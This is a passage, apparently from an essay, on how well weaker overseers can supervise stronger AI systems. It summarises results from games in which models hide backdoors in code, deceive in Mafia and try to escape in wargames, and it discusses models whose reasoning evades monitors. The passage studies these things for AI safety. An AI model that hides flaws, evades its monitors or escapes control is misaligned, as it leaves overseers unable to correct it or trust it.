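With equal ratings, *x* is 0 and the overseer wins half the time. If the other system is 200 points ahead, *x* is 0.5, 10ˣ is about 3.16, and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If it is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins 9% of the time.

Skill at a particular game isn't the same as general ability, so Engels and colleagues relate the two with a line that has two bends. Below some level of general ability, a player can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line with general ability until there is nothing more to gain, and then it levels off. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

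They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then had language models play both sides of four games and extended the fitted lines to a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
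| Mafia | Work with other players to find the one secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. So all four estimated scores are poor, even assuming developers use the best number of intermediate systems, each overseeing the next.

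The same model can test whether small steps solve the problem. The table below applies the model's formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for both sides.

| Number of steps | Game is even when both sides are equally able | Overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally able |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
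| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

When the task favours neither side, splitting the capability gap into smaller steps makes oversight less likely to succeed, because the overseer is still slightly outmatched at every step and has to win all of them. Small steps help only if the task favours the overseer, and even then too many do harm. The optimistic argument therefore requires both a small gap between generations and oversight that is considerably easier than evading it.

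A single rating also doesn't show what a system is better at. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often as attackers only because they were better at producing flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models. An overseer who knew only the ratings would wrongly prepare for more skillful deception.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to human intelligence. As it overtakes people on one ability after another, it becomes harder to tell how capable a system is overall. He also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading models' written reasoning, partly because newer models can do more without writing any. A system could therefore be only slightly ahead of people on average but far ahead in the one ability that lets it escape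 notice.

Two overseers with the same rating may also need different help. If one has never seen the relevant document and the other can't follow its reasoning, a verified quotation could solve the first overseer's problem but do nothing for the second. Debate similarly did more for judges who lacked a text than for judges who lacked ability.

### Extending the curve past human ability

The estimates at 400 points are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues used 14 models that ranged from 1103 to 1377 on the Arena scale, so the widest gap they could test was 274 points. All the overseers were also language models, so the curves don't describe human overseers at any level.

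The straight-line trend in these results may not continue, and the researchers' own model includes bends. An overseer who lacks a crucial concept might be on the flat part at the bottom, where general improvement doesn't help until they learn it. A bend could also favour the overseer. Someone with a reliable proof checker does equally well against a mediocre mathematician and a superhuman one, so the size of the gap stops mattering. Results from the sloping part of the line don't show which of these bends comes next.

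The scale may also fail when systems surpass human judgment, which is when people need it most. Arena ratings depend on voters being able to tell which answer is better. If two systems both answer a question too well for any voter to judge, the votes will reflect style or chance, and the systems may get similar ratings even if one is far more capable. In three of the four games, the researchers already knew the truth, because they had answer keys for the debates, had assigned the roles in Mafia and had asked for the hidden flaws. In the fourth, a language model decided who won each wargame.

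Chess would allow a more direct test of whether the curve bends at the limit of human knowledge. Researchers could measure how well players at each level judge advice from an adviser rated 400 points above them, with some of the advice deliberately bad. They could fit a curve to the results for human advisers and see whether it predicts how well grandmasters judge advice from an engine 400 points above them. A still stronger engine could check the players' judgments. If grandmasters did much worse than the curve predicted, a likely reason would be that no human has the knowledge needed to judge the advice. If they did about as well as predicted, that would be good evidence for the analogy in chess, though not yet in subjects where no engine can check the judgments.
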